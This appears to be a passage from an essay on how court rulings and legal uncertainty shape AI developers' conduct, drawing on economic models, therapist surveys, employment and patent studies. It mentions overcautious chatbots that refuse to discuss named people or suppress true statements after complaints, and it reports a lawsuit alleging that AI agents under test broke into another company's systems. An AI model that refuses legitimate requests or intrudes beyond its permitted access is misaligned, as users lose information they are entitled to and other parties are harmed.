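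No single court can settle all disagreements of this kind. Copyright is federal law, so the Supreme Court can settle the meaning of fair use for the whole country. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, on which each state's highest court has final authority. The Supreme Court could decide whether chatbot replies are protected speech or whether Section 230 covers them, but not whether a chatbot is a product under Florida law. California, where many of the largest developers are based, could settle its own law fairly quickly once an appeal is decided, because a published decision of its Court of Appeal binds every trial court in the state.

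The newest case concerns harm to other companies and the public. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No judge has ruled on this, so developers can't yet conclude anything from the case about their legal duties when testing such agents. If it reaches judgment, the court may have to decide what precautions a reasonable developer takes before running agents in a test. California could also settle, but states usually put such settlements into a public court order, so other developers could still read the terms.

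## What a firm can infer from a few decided cases

A developer that has read the judgments on Baidu and the Ultraman platforms still has to guess where the line runs between the defendants who lost and those who won. Economists have modelled this kind of guess for decades, and their work helps explain when a few cases can guide or mislead a firm.

### When a written rule is worth its cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal commands by when officials fill in the details. They set the details of a *rule*, such as "answer every complaint within two days", in advance. A court fills in the details of a *standard*, such as "take reasonable care", when it judges conduct that has already happened. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to study the problem first. Standards take more work to use because each firm has to predict what a court will decide and each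 court has to work out the answer.

Suppose it costs $500,000 to study how quickly chatbot providers can correct false statements and to write a deadline into law. With the deadline, each provider spends $2,000 to check its duty. Without it, each spends $20,000 on lawyers who try to predict how quickly a court would expect a correction. The deadline saves $18,000 per provider, so it pays for itself once 28 providers face the question. With only three providers, it would be cheaper to wait until somebody sued.

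Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of chemical waste. Many small dry cleaners dispose of the same fluids and could not easily study the effects themselves, so regulators should specify the permitted methods. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, writing such a rule might be wasted effort. Complaints about chatbots are more like the dry cleaners' waste, so by this reasoning the SPC should have put a deadline in its notice rule. Tests in which AI agents might break into another company's computers are closer to the rare substance. The number of judgments is a poor guide to how common conduct is, because victims may seldom notice the harm or most disputes may settle.

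Kaplow describes a precedent as partly converting a standard into a rule, and asks why a legal system should wait for a court to do this. Until the court rules, firms lack guidance, and someone still has to work out the rule eventually. Waiting makes sense if it brings new information, but a case provides the facts of only one dispute, while a study could cover hundreds. This objection is strong for complaint deadlines, since a survey of providers could have informed a deadline years ago. It is weaker for products that nobody had yet built, although officials can revise a rule when they learn more.

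### Why a vague standard can produce too much care

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that legal uncertainty can lead firms to take either more or less care. Firms may take less care because they might get away with it.

In their model, a firm chooses how much risk, *x*, to impose on others. *L(x)* is the harm it can expect to cause, and *F(x)* is the chance that a court will find that level of risk unlawful and make the firm pay for all the harm. The best level for society is the one at which the firm's gain from slightly more risk equals the extra harm. At that level, the firm's incentive depends on the sign of this expression:

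[1 − *F(x)*] × *L′(x)* − *F′(x)* × *L(x)*

Here *L′(x)* is the harm that one more unit of risk adds, and *F′(x)* is how much that unit raises the chance of liability. The firm takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative.

Suppose the chance of liability is 50 per cent, the expected harm is 100, and one more unit of risk adds 4. The firm expects to avoid paying for 2 of the extra 4, which tempts it to take the risk. But if the extra unit also raises the chance of liability by 3 percentage points, the firm expects to pay 3 more for the harm it was already causing. That is more than the 2 it avoids, so the firm is too careful. If the extra unit raises the chance by only 1 point, the firm expects to pay only 1 more for that harm, and it is not careful enough.

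Firms tend to be too careful when they know roughly where courts will draw the line, because a little more care then greatly improves their chance of winning. When they have little idea, the same extra care barely changes that chance, and they are more likely not to be careful enough. Calfee and Craswell show that firms can err in either direction even if courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

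Firms have an incentive to be too careful because what they pay jumps once they fall just short of the standard. If courts charged them only for the harm beyond what a compliant firm would have caused, that incentive would disappear and only the temptation to do too little would remain. American copyright law creates a very large jump by setting a minimum award for each registered work, and Anthropic settled rather than let a jury apply it. Firms that dislike risk are even more cautious. Kaplow mentions defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests for fear of lawsuits, as a possible example. The AI equivalent would be a chatbot that refused to discuss any named person.

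### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot provider can choose any level of care from 0 to 100, and each unit costs it 1 million yuan. Courts would hold it liable for care below 50, but it does not know that. It has read two published cases, in which a company with care of 30 lost and a company with care of 60 won. It concludes that the threshold is somewhere between 30 and 60 and treats every value in that range as equally likely. At a care level of 45, half of the possible thresholds are higher, so it estimates a 50 per cent chance of losing. For any care level between 30 and 60, its estimate is (60 − care) ÷ 30.

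The provider adds the cost of its care to the loss it expects in court. The table assumes a lawsuit is certain and gives all costs in millions of yuan.

| Care | Chance of losing | Total if losing costs 90 | Total if losing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 + 90 = **90** | 0 + 20 = **20** |
| 30 | 100% | 30 + 90 = **120** | 30 + 20 = **50** |
| 45 | 50% | 45 + 45 = **90** | 45 + 10 = **55** |
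| 54 | 20% | 54 + 18 = **72** | 54 + 4 = **58** |
| 60 | 0% | 60 + 0 = **60** | 60 + 0 = **60** |

If losing costs 90, the cheapest choice is 60, which is 10 more than the law requires. Each unit of care above 30 costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by 3, so the provider keeps adding care until it is sure not to lose. If losing costs 20, the cheapest choice is 0. No further judgment could change that, because the provider already knows the line is at 30 or higher, and even care of 30 costs more than losing.

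If losing costs 55 instead, the provider takes no care at all. It would comply if it knew the line was at 50, but it can infer from the two cases only that 60 is safe, and 60 is more than 55. The same two cases therefore make one firm too careful and another careless, depending on what losing costs them. Courts could not get the provider to choose 50 by changing the size of the award, because it chooses 0 if losing costs less than 60 and 60 if losing costs more.

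The provider facing a loss of 90 would also prefer a clear rule requiring care of 55, because it would save 5, even though that rule is stricter than the standard the courts apply. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* uses similar reasoning to explain why large, well-advised corporations accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear.

### Adding cases, near the line and far from it

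Suppose the courts publish another case, in which a company with care of 52 won. The provider then knows that the line is no higher than 52, so it can be safe with 8 less care than before.

| Cost of losing | Care if the provider knows the line is 50 | Care after a loss at 30 and a win at 60 | Care after a further win at 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 50 | 0 | 52 |
| 90 | 50 | 60 | 52 |

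The new case leads the overcautious provider to relax its precautions and gives the careless one a reason to comply. If it had been a loss at 48, neither would have changed its behaviour, because 60 would still be the lowest level either knew to be safe. A judgment that clears a defendant and describes its precautions, as the Hangzhou hallucination ruling did, can therefore be more useful to a cautious developer than another judgment against a careless defendant.

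Losses near the line matter more to firms that gamble on where it is. Suppose a provider is 90 per cent sure that the line is at 40 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is at 60. If losing costs 90, the provider chooses 40, because its expected cost is 40 + 9 = 49, compared with 60 for choosing 60. The line is in fact at 60, so the provider would lose in court. A published loss by another firm at 48 would show the provider that the line is not at 40, and it would move to 60.

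If the courts publish only clear-cut cases, a loss at 10 and a win at 100, the legal standard could lie anywhere in a range 90 wide. For a provider that would lose 90, each extra unit of care within that range saves exactly what it costs, so every level from 10 to 100 costs 100 in total. Doing nothing costs 90, so the provider does nothing. A provider that would lose 150 spends 100 on complete safety, twice the care that the law requires. Courts have an understandable reason to choose such cases, since nobody disputes the lesson, but a firm learns little from them about where the standard lies.

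Ordinary litigation may produce more informative cases without anyone planning it. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 1984 theory by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, in which a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the claimant's chances differ by more than they would save by settling. Disputes whose facts fall close to the legal standard are the most likely to reach trial, while one-sided disputes settle. Later studies support the idea that trials are a selected sample, but not the simple prediction that claimants should win about half of them. Common law countries gain an advantage from this selection only if the judge explains the result in a published opinion.

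### Who chooses the cases

Whoever selects the cases can also move the line that lower courts apply, even if every judgment is correct. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) treats precedents as labelled examples from which a lower court learns a rule. In one version of the model, the lower court decides each new dispute the same way as the most similar earlier one. If a company with care of 30 lost and one with care of 60 won, the court would put the line halfway between them, at 45, and wrongly clear companies with care between 45 and the correct line of 50.

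An industry group that wanted a more lenient rule could bring a case about a company with care of 52. The high court would correctly rule for the company, and the lower court would move its line down to 41, halfway between 30 and 52. Consumer groups could correct this by bringing a case about a company with care of 48. That company would lose, and the line would move up to 50. Dutz and colleagues also show that a litigant can benefit from bringing a case it is sure to lose, and that choosing the most helpful case at each step can prevent it from reaching its eventual goal. They warn that the model is too simple to support many conclusions about real courts.

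The researchers also connect their work with the *teaching dimension*, the smallest number of examples that teaches a learner a rule. If the SPC knew that the line was at 50, it could teach this almost exactly with a loss at 48 and a win at 52. A loss at 20 and a win at 80 would also work if every reader assumed the line was at the midpoint, but a company that treats the whole gap as uncertain would learn only that the line is somewhere between 20 and 80. To choose the right pair, the SPC has to know where the line is, and for new AI products it often doesn't.

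### New features, reasons and recurring facts

Suppose the provider adds a voice assistant, and no court has decided a case about one. If the old cases are no guide and the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a provider that would lose 90 if held liable takes no care, because each extra unit of care costs 1 and reduces its expected loss by only 0.9. But if it thinks there is an even chance that courts will treat voice assistants like text chatbots, care of 60 becomes worthwhile. With that much care, the provider is certainly safe if the old line applies and has a 40 per cent chance of losing if it does not, so its total expected cost is 60 + 18 = 78, compared with 90 if it takes no care. Care of 60 is better than none whenever the chance that the old line applies is above one in six.

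A stated reason makes that chance easier to judge. If a court says that a company lost because it ignored a complaint, a voice developer can see that the reason applies to its own product. *What About the Precedent*, a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights, offers some evidence that reasons matter more than facts. It measured how much the cases cited in judgments reveal about the outcomes of later cases. The arguments in an earlier case shared 0.38 nats (a unit of information) with the later outcome, while its facts shared 0.18. Under some provisions, however, the facts revealed more, apparently where the legal concept was less straightforward. "Reasonable care" for an AI system could easily be such a concept, so a developer should read both.

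For a case to guide firms, its facts also have to recur. A case about handling complaints will probably stay useful longer than one about a particular type of image filter, because providers will still receive complaints after they replace the filter.

### Whether the threat is real

The calculations so far assume that somebody sues and that the court applies the published line. For the provider that would lose 90, care of 60 is cheaper than doing nothing only if the chance of a suit is above two in three. Care also stops being worthwhile if more than one judge in three would ignore the win at 60 and hold the provider liable anyway. When judges follow guiding cases without citing them, this is as useful to a company as open citation, provided that the company can tell they do it.

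The cost of losing depends on more than the award. The Guangzhou award over Ultraman was small, so a platform that has to pay it is like the provider that loses 20, but only if the order to block the pictures also costs it little. A large award can also cost the owners of a small company little. If a start-up has assets of 20 and its owners are not personally liable, an award of 90 costs them only 20.

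### How much real cases narrow the range

Real disputes are harder to place on a scale than those in the example. Lera and colleagues used software to forecast whether 102,721 American civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 would end in a claimant win, a claimant loss or a settlement, using only the documents in the court record at each stage. The forecasts were right 61 per cent of the time, while the most common outcome, a claimant loss, made up 44 per cent of cases. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the best predictor, which supports the idea of learning from examples.

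But intellectual property disputes, business disputes and cases involving companies were among the least predictable, and in unpredictable cases more information about the facts, judge and lawyers did little to improve predictions. Most lawsuits against AI developers fall into one of these groups. When the software put the chance of a win or a loss above 90 per cent, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time. A company can therefore rely on close comparisons, but a new product will have few of them.

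The line drawn by earlier cases can also move. In 2007 the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer modelled judges who distinguish earlier cases to suit their own preferences. They concluded that the law still improves on average, because each distinction adds a relevant fact and opposing biases tend to cancel out. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) examines 461 American state appeal decisions on construction disputes from 1970 to 2005, all involving a rule that limits negligence claims for purely financial losses. Its findings are less reassuring, because the law never settled and developed differently in different states.

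Suppose the line starts at 50 and rises by 4 a year because courts compare developers with their competitors, as the Hangzhou court did. A company that copied the winner at 52 would be below the line after one year, even though no court had overruled the case. It has reason to keep some extra margin, and to pay more attention to when the conduct in a judgment took place than to when the judgment was published.

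### What the model leaves out

Damage to a company's reputation can matter more than its losses in court. If the provider that loses 20 in court also loses 70 in business because customers read about the case, its total loss is 90, and it raises its care from zero to 60. News coverage of a case may therefore affect developers more than its legal status does. Investors can add to the loss, for example by delaying a funding round until a lawsuit is over. A lawsuit can also harm a company before any judgment, as it did Ross Intelligence, which closed before its case was decided.

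A regulator can change how much care firms take without any new court judgment. Suppose it requires care of 40 and reliably fines anyone below that level 50. The provider that would lose only 20 in court now pays 70 if it does nothing, but about 53, including its expected loss in court, if it takes care of 40. It therefore chooses 40, which is still below the courts' line of 50. An observer who saw its care rise from 0 to 40 after a publicised judgment might wrongly credit the court. Kaplow notes that public statements by enforcement agencies can also guide firms, so the regulator may not have to issue a fine.

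The model also treats the company as one person with one budget. But an in-house lawyer will probably hear more about a lawsuit the company loses than about a useful feature it never launched, and may recommend 60 even when 52 would do. A product manager whose bonus depends on launching on time has the opposite incentive. The same published case could therefore lead two similar companies to different decisions, depending on whether the lawyer or the product manager has the final say.

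## How firms have responded to court rulings

The strongest evidence that court rulings change conduct comes from outside AI. Researchers have surveyed psychotherapists about a California case, compared employment in American states whose courts ruled at different times, and counted software patents before and after a Supreme Court decision. AI developers have had less time to react to rulings, and nobody seems to have studied their responses as carefully.

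### A case that nearly every therapist knew

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. Her parents sued, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists had a duty to warn the intended victim in such cases. After professional associations protested, the court reheard the case and in 1976 replaced the duty to warn with a broader duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim. *Psychotherapists' Duty to Warn* (Small, 1985) explains that a warning was only one way to meet this duty, and that the right step depended on the circumstances.

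*Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports a survey of California psychiatrists and psychologists about the *Tarasoff* ruling. About 1,800 were sent a questionnaire and 872 replied. More than 98 per cent of those who answered the relevant question had heard of the case. Few companies could expect their staff to be that well informed about a court decision.

Therapists were much less sure of what the courts required.

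| Point of law | What the courts had held | Therapists who thought otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of suicide | Not covered | 15% |
| Threats to property | Not covered | 12% |
| Threats unlikely to be carried out | Not covered | 29% |
| Threats that name no specific victim | Sometimes covered, after later rulings | 96% |

The last row may overstate therapists' ignorance, because some probably answered with only the original case in mind and ignored the later ones. But it fits the rest of the survey. Therapists knew the story of Poddar and Tarasoff, which had one identifiable victim, but had missed the less dramatic decisions that extended the original ruling.

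Givelber, Bowers and Blitch surveyed therapists in 1980 and published the results as *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (1984). According to Rosenhan and colleagues, the survey found that therapists generally mistook the duty to protect for a duty to warn, and that the withdrawn 1974 ruling had affected attitudes and behaviour far more than the ruling that replaced it. A duty to warn is simpler to remember and carry out. *Back to the past in California* (2006), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, traces how this mistake contributed to simplified jury instructions and two appeal decisions in 2004 that assumed a duty to warn.

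California's legislature had meanwhile put the duty into a statute, which protects therapists who make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Only 30 per cent of the therapists in the 1987 survey said they knew of the statute, and barely half of those knew whom they had to tell. The comparison with the case is not quite fair, because the statute was about two years old and the case more than ten. Even so, it supports Xi Jinping's remark that one case is better than a dozen documents, at least for making people aware that a duty exists, although the statute was the better guide to how to meet it.

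### What the therapists did differently

Toni Pryor Wise, a Stanford student, surveyed California therapists about a year after the second ruling. Rosenhan and colleagues later compared her results with their own.

| Therapists who said that, since the ruling, they | About 1977 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Were more afraid of lawsuits | 56% | 49% |
| Discussed dangerousness with patients more often | 27% | 37% |
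| Paid more attention to minor threats | 19% | 32% |
| Consulted other professionals more often | 33% | 41% |
| Had changed the way they kept records | 28% | 32% |

Fear declined slightly as the changes in practice spread, which suggests that the new habits had become part of ordinary professional training. The legal risk was small, with only two of the 872 therapists reporting that they had ever been sued over this duty. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) found 70 appeal cases of this type in the United States between 1985 and 2006, and only six verdicts for the claimant.

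It is harder to say how much the ruling changed whether therapists warned potential victims. By 1987, 39 per cent of therapists had done so at least once, compared with 17 per cent before the ruling. The survey also asked whether therapists would warn a victim if the law did not require it, and 69 per cent replied only that it would depend on the circumstances. Rosenhan and colleagues include these therapists in the 97.5 per cent they report would or probably would warn a victim. Their conclusion that the ruling largely matched what therapists already believed therefore reads too much into the answers. Among therapists who had warned a victim, 42 per cent gave concern for the patient as their main reason and 39 per cent gave fear of liability under the ruling.

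Therapists' answers to a question about infection are the clearest sign that the law itself mattered. Asked whether they would tell a patient's sexual partner that the patient had syphilis, herpes or the AIDS virus, 62 per cent said no. A person with AIDS could endanger a partner's life as surely as a violent patient could, but no court had applied the duty to infections. California's limits on disclosing HIV test results at the time may explain part of the reluctance. Still, most therapists did not extend the case's reasoning to a new kind of danger. A developer that reads a ruling about a text chatbot may be just as slow to apply it to a voice assistant.

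The ruling also had effects the court did not want. About 46 per cent of the therapists said they avoided potentially dangerous patients, and 40 per cent of these, or nearly one therapist in five overall, gave fear of liability as at least part of the reason. Edwards, in a 2014 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, compared homicide rates across states that adopted different duties at different times. Mandatory duties to warn were associated with a 5 per cent rise in homicides, perhaps because patients who feared exposure stayed away from treatment. The effect seems large for a rule that applies only to people in therapy, so the estimate calls for some caution. If it is even partly right, the rule left some potential victims worse off even though therapists obeyed it.

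Surveys are a weak guide to behavior because people often describe themselves as they would like to be. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*, a later study in a psychiatric journal, instead used records of what therapists had done and counted 337 notifications to the San Francisco police over five years. Therapists were therefore warning the authorities more than once a week. But the records are weak evidence of the original ruling's effect, because by then therapists were directed by statute to notify the police.

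### Employers and the right to dismiss

American employers could traditionally dismiss a worker at any time without a reason, unless a contract or statute prevented it. From the 1970s, courts in many states made exceptions. The most important was the *implied contract*, under which an employer's words and practices could amount to a promise. For example, a court might enforce a staff handbook's assurance that the company dismissed people only for good cause.

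Because different states adopted the exceptions in different years, economists could compare employment in a state before and after its courts changed the law, using the other states to allow for national trends. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found that the implied-contract exception reduced state employment rates by between 0.8 and 1.7 per cent. In a state where 60 of every 100 adults had jobs, that would mean about half a job to one job fewer per 100 adults. Women and less educated workers, who change jobs often, lost most at first. An earlier version of the study found that the longer-term losses fell on older and more educated workers, who were the most likely to sue under the new law.

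This is the best available evidence that firms respond to court rulings, because it measures what firms did and has a comparison group. But firms responded selectively. Autor and colleagues found no robust effect from two other exceptions that courts had widely adopted. One protected workers dismissed for reasons that offended public policy, such as refusing to break the law, and the other required employers to act in good faith. A likely reason for the difference is that almost every large employer had a handbook, while few wanted to dismiss people for refusing to commit crimes.

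Economists' earlier estimates ranged from no effect on jobs to a very large loss. Autor and colleagues re-examined the two leading studies and traced one of the discrepancies to how researchers had coded key court decisions, which determines when a state's law counts as having changed. If researchers could disagree about that years later, employers reading their state's judgments as they appeared could hardly have been certain of it.

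Employers mostly relied on advice about the judgments rather than reading them. *Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, 1992) studied this advice for the implied-contract exception to at-will employment. It estimated the risk to employers from published cases in six states and compared it with the risk described in personnel and law journals. The journals made the threat look far greater than the cases did.

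The two studies concern the same legal change. Most employers heard about the rulings from people who had a reason to make them sound urgent. Employers may have hired fewer people because dismissal had become riskier, or because their advisers told them it had become much riskier than it was. The employment figures can't separate these two explanations.

Employers could also add a disclaimer to their handbooks, which was cheaper than hiring fewer people. In 1985 the New Jersey Supreme Court made handbook promises enforceable but said an employer could avoid being bound by including a clear and prominent disclaimer. When a court describes a way to avoid liability, lawyers are likely to recommend it. An AI provider might likewise respond to a ruling on false statements by enlarging the warning under the chat window, which costs much less than improving the model.

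### Software patents after *Alice*

In June 2014 the US Supreme Court decided *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, a dispute over patents on a computerised way to reduce the risk that one side of a financial deal would fail to pay. The court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because someone implements it on an ordinary computer. That reasoning made many software patents look vulnerable.

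Companies and their lawyers reacted quickly to the *Alice* ruling. About a year later, Managing IP (2015) reported that US business method patent applications had fallen 52.4%. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A rabbit hole to innovation land*, also describe a dramatic decline in software patents and a major shift in American patent policy. Some of the fall in business method applications may be relabelling, because lawyers can sometimes describe the same invention so that it falls into a different patent office category. But a fall of half in about a year is much larger than any effect in the studies of therapists or employers.

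The explanation is probably who applies the ruling. Nobody checks a therapist's judgment unless a patient hurts someone, whereas an examiner reads every patent application. The patent office issued instructions to its examiners within days of *Alice*. *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) therefore studied the ruling's influence on examiners and applicants together. An applicant that ignored *Alice* could expect a refusal within a year or two, so it did not have to estimate the chance of a lawsuit.

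Chinese regulators could do something similar with exemplary cases, because providers already have to file their public AI services before launch. If officials asked each applicant how it complies with the notice rule or the ban on cloning voices, those rules would reach every provider at once, including the many that will never appear in court.

According to *The Scope of Software Patent Protection in the Digital Age*, an article in an information systems journal, narrower patent protection after *Alice* was also associated with more open-source activity and better sales at software firms. If competitors could copy an idea anyway, firms had less reason to keep their code closed. Merely removing a legal right seems to have changed business strategy, and a future ruling on who owns AI output could do the same. If customers could not own the pictures they generated, image companies might compete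 on editing tools that let customers add enough human work to qualify for copyright.

### How a judgment turns into advice

A court decision about an AI product usually reaches a developer in several steps. Outside law firms send clients short alerts, often within days and often based on a press release or news report because the judgment isn't public yet. An in-house lawyer reads a few of these and drafts a policy, a product manager turns the policy into a requirement, and engineers build it. Each of them simplifies the previous version, and few see the judgment.

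The ruling on the accountant whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster can serve as an illustration. The court decided that six weeks was too long to leave her complaint unread. A law firm's alert advises clients to "respond promptly to all complaints", and the in-house lawyer, who needs a specific deadline, sets it at 48 hours. The engineers cannot investigate complaints that fast, so they block every statement that anyone complains about. Suppose the company receives 1,000 complaints a month, 300 of them from people who want to hide accurate information. It now suppresses 300 true statements a month, although the ruling did not require this, and nobody is likely to sue over them.

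Advisers have reasons to be cautious. A lawyer who underestimates a risk may lose the client when the lawsuit arrives, while a client can't easily see the money it wasted on an unnecessary precaution. Law firms also use their alerts to find work, which they won't get by reporting that little has changed. Personnel managers gain influence when their company believes that every dismissal needs their approval. These incentives would explain the pattern that Edelman and colleagues found, though a gap between cases and articles does not by itself show why the writers exaggerated.

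Legal advice can also be too optimistic. The law firm CMS, for example, read the Hangzhou ruling on Ultraman as a decision that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Lawyers may favour such readings because they know that clients who want to train on other people's works welcome them.

The therapists' experience also suggests that advisers may pass on a famous case and neglect the law that followed it. Professional associations had campaigned for a statute to limit therapists' liability, but after it passed, most of their members did not know about it. Rosenhan and colleagues suspect that the associations had made little effort to explain the statute or that members had not taken it in. A Chinese developer that knows only *Li v. Liu* is likewise unaware of the law that followed it.

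In-house lawyers can correct some of this. They know the product, can ask for the full judgment, and can compare the defendant's safeguards with their company's. Their most useful note would list what the losing company did, what the court relied on, and which of those facts also hold for their service. Writing it takes several hours, and many developers release updates every week.

### What AI companies changed, and when

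AI companies have changed their products and practices in ways that fit what courts have said, but the timing suggests that judgments caused relatively few of these changes.

| Change | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sets out to buy and scan printed books | Early 2024 | Copyright suits over AI training, but no ruling |
| OpenAI withdraws a voice called Sky | May 2024 | Letters from the lawyers of the actress Scarlett Johansson |
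| Character.AI adds crisis messages and adjusts its model for minors | October 2024 | Megan Garcia's suit, the same week |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | September 2025 | The Raine family's suit, a month earlier |
| OpenAI promises rights holders more control over characters in its Sora video app | October 2025 | Objections in the days after the app's launch |
| Udio, a music generator, stops users from downloading songs | October 2025 | A settlement with Universal Music |
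| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | October 2025 | A regulator's inquiry, a Senate bill and a preliminary ruling |

In most instances, someone had sued or threatened to sue. A lawsuit brings bad publicity as soon as the claimant files it, and a company that waits for judgment risks more injuries and more claimants. American evidence law also makes it safer to add a safeguard early. Under the federal rules, a claimant generally cannot use an improvement made after an injury to prove negligence, and many state courts follow a similar rule.

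Character.AI's restriction on minors looks more like a response to a court than any other change, but the timing leaves its cause unclear. In May 2025 Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. On 29 October the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, and the change took effect on 25 November. Before the announcement, the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from the company and several competitors, and California had enacted a law on companion chatbots. Senators had also introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before. In explaining its decision, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The ruling probably added to the pressure, because the suit would continue and become more expensive, but the regulators' actions and the bill better explain the timing.

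OpenAI acted before any judge had ruled on a chatbot suit against it over a suicide. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promising parental controls, which it released about a month later. Publicity and the prospect of a trial seem to have been enough to prompt these steps.

Developers also began buying data before courts ruled on the practice. In early 2024, Anthropic hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to obtain books. Judge Alsup later wrote that the company had become less keen on pirated copies for legal reasons. Authors did not sue until August 2024, and Alsup did not approve the scanning until June 2025. His ruling rewarded a precaution Anthropic had already taken, though the company had also kept the pirated files. Other developers had started paying for text even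 earlier. OpenAI agreed a licence with the Associated Press in July 2023 and another with the German publisher Axel Springer that December, two weeks before the *New York Times* sued it.

The Anthropic settlement may not have made licensing much more attractive. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay 5,000 dollars to use a book for three years, with author and publisher each receiving half. Anthropic later paid about 3,000 dollars for each pirated book. On those figures, the settlement cost less per book than the licence. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's legal fees, the threat of a far larger jury award, the settlement's lack of any right to future use, and the cheaper lawful option of buying and scanning books.

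Filters for protected material have come mostly from lawsuits and negotiation. Stability AI blocked the disputed prompts while Getty's case was still going on. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023, and in January 2025 a judge approved an agreement that Anthropic would keep its existing filters and apply them to new models. The agreement binds only Anthropic and includes no finding that it broke the law. OpenAI changed its policy on Sora three days after the app's launch, without any court involvement.

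Some companies required consent for synthetic voices before the main rulings. In 2021, Microsoft already required a recorded statement of consent from the speaker before building a custom synthetic voice. When OpenAI previewed its voice-cloning tool, a month before the Beijing Internet Court decided Yin's case, it required its partners to get the speaker's explicit consent. Large companies had evidently foreseen the problem, and the judgment mattered more for firms like the one that built a product from Yin's recording without asking her.

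Earlier rulings can still influence companies. A company may settle or add a filter because those rulings lead it to expect that a judge could rule against it. But outsiders can't tell from a product change alone whether the company was reacting to the law, its customers or its investors. Companies seldom explain their reasons, and saying publicly that they feared losing in court would not help them in the next lawsuit.

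### The Chinese evidence

No published study seems to have measured whether a guiding case, a typical case or a local court ruling changed how Chinese firms behave. The careful research, including Xu's citation count and the text-reuse study by Chen and colleagues, covers how judges use official examples, and firms may not respond to the same examples that judges do.

The gap has a practical cause. American economists could compare states because courts adopted new rules in different years, but an SPC guiding case or opinion applies nationwide on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Local typical cases would offer a better test. A researcher could compare the user agreements of voice apps based in Beijing and elsewhere to see whether the Beijing firms added consent terms sooner after the ruling in Yin's case. But the large platforms serve the whole country and follow the same legal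 news, so firms elsewhere would probably react too.

Administrative rules would make it hard to attribute changes in firms' practices to court rulings. Since January 2023, 15 months before the Beijing judgment, Chinese regulations on synthetic media have required services that edit faces or voices to prompt their users to tell the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. A consent term added to a Chinese app in 2023 cannot be a response to the ruling, and one added in 2025 could be a response to either the ruling or the regulations.

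In the first Ultraman case, the lawsuit led the operator to add keyword filters before the hearing. At the hearing, the court found that other words related to the character still produced similar pictures, and in its judgment it ordered the operator to block those too. Baidu's response to the Nanjing lawyer's victory was less welcome, since its chat service afterwards gave a reporter no information about him.

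These reactions came from companies that courts had ordered to act or might soon order to act. Exemplary cases are supposed to influence companies that were never in court, and there is hardly any evidence on whether they do. The closest example is the Guangdong housing official who reversed a decision after reading the Harbin case, but he worked for a public body.

### Large and small firms

A firm's size affects how it learns about a ruling and how it can respond. A large developer has lawyers who can read the full judgment and the money to buy millions of books or build a separate model for teenagers. A start-up with ten employees may know only the headline. Similarly, a therapist in private practice had almost certainly heard of *Tarasoff* but could well be wrong about what it required.

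The therapist survey allows a rough check of whether belonging to a larger organisation helps people understand the law. Psychiatrists were much more likely than psychologists to have links with a private hospital (61 per cent against 34) and less likely to have no affiliation at all (6 per cent against 22). They were less likely to think, wrongly, that the duty covered suicide threats (6 per cent against 23), but also less likely to know about the California statute (about 26 per cent against 40). Psychiatrists also have different training, so the survey is weak evidence at best that affiliation improves understanding of the law.

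Small firms often comply with court rulings through their suppliers. The operator in the first Ultraman case rented its image model, and most small chatbot companies also rent theirs. If a supplier starts blocking images of Ultraman after a ruling, thousands of its customers comply without having heard of the case. But if the filter is too broad, it will also block lawful requests in every product built on the model, and small firms are seldom in a position to ask for a narrower one.

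Lawsuits also affect large and small developers differently. Anthropic could afford its settlement, while Ross Intelligence closed because of its legal costs alone. A small developer may therefore give up a lawful product that it cannot afford to defend, while a large one may have enough money to keep a legally doubtful product and defend it in court. Some small firms instead ignore the law, reasonably assuming that claimants prefer defendants with money. The studies of therapists, employers and patents all measured the average response, so they would not show these differences even if the same ruling had pushed small firms in opposite directions.
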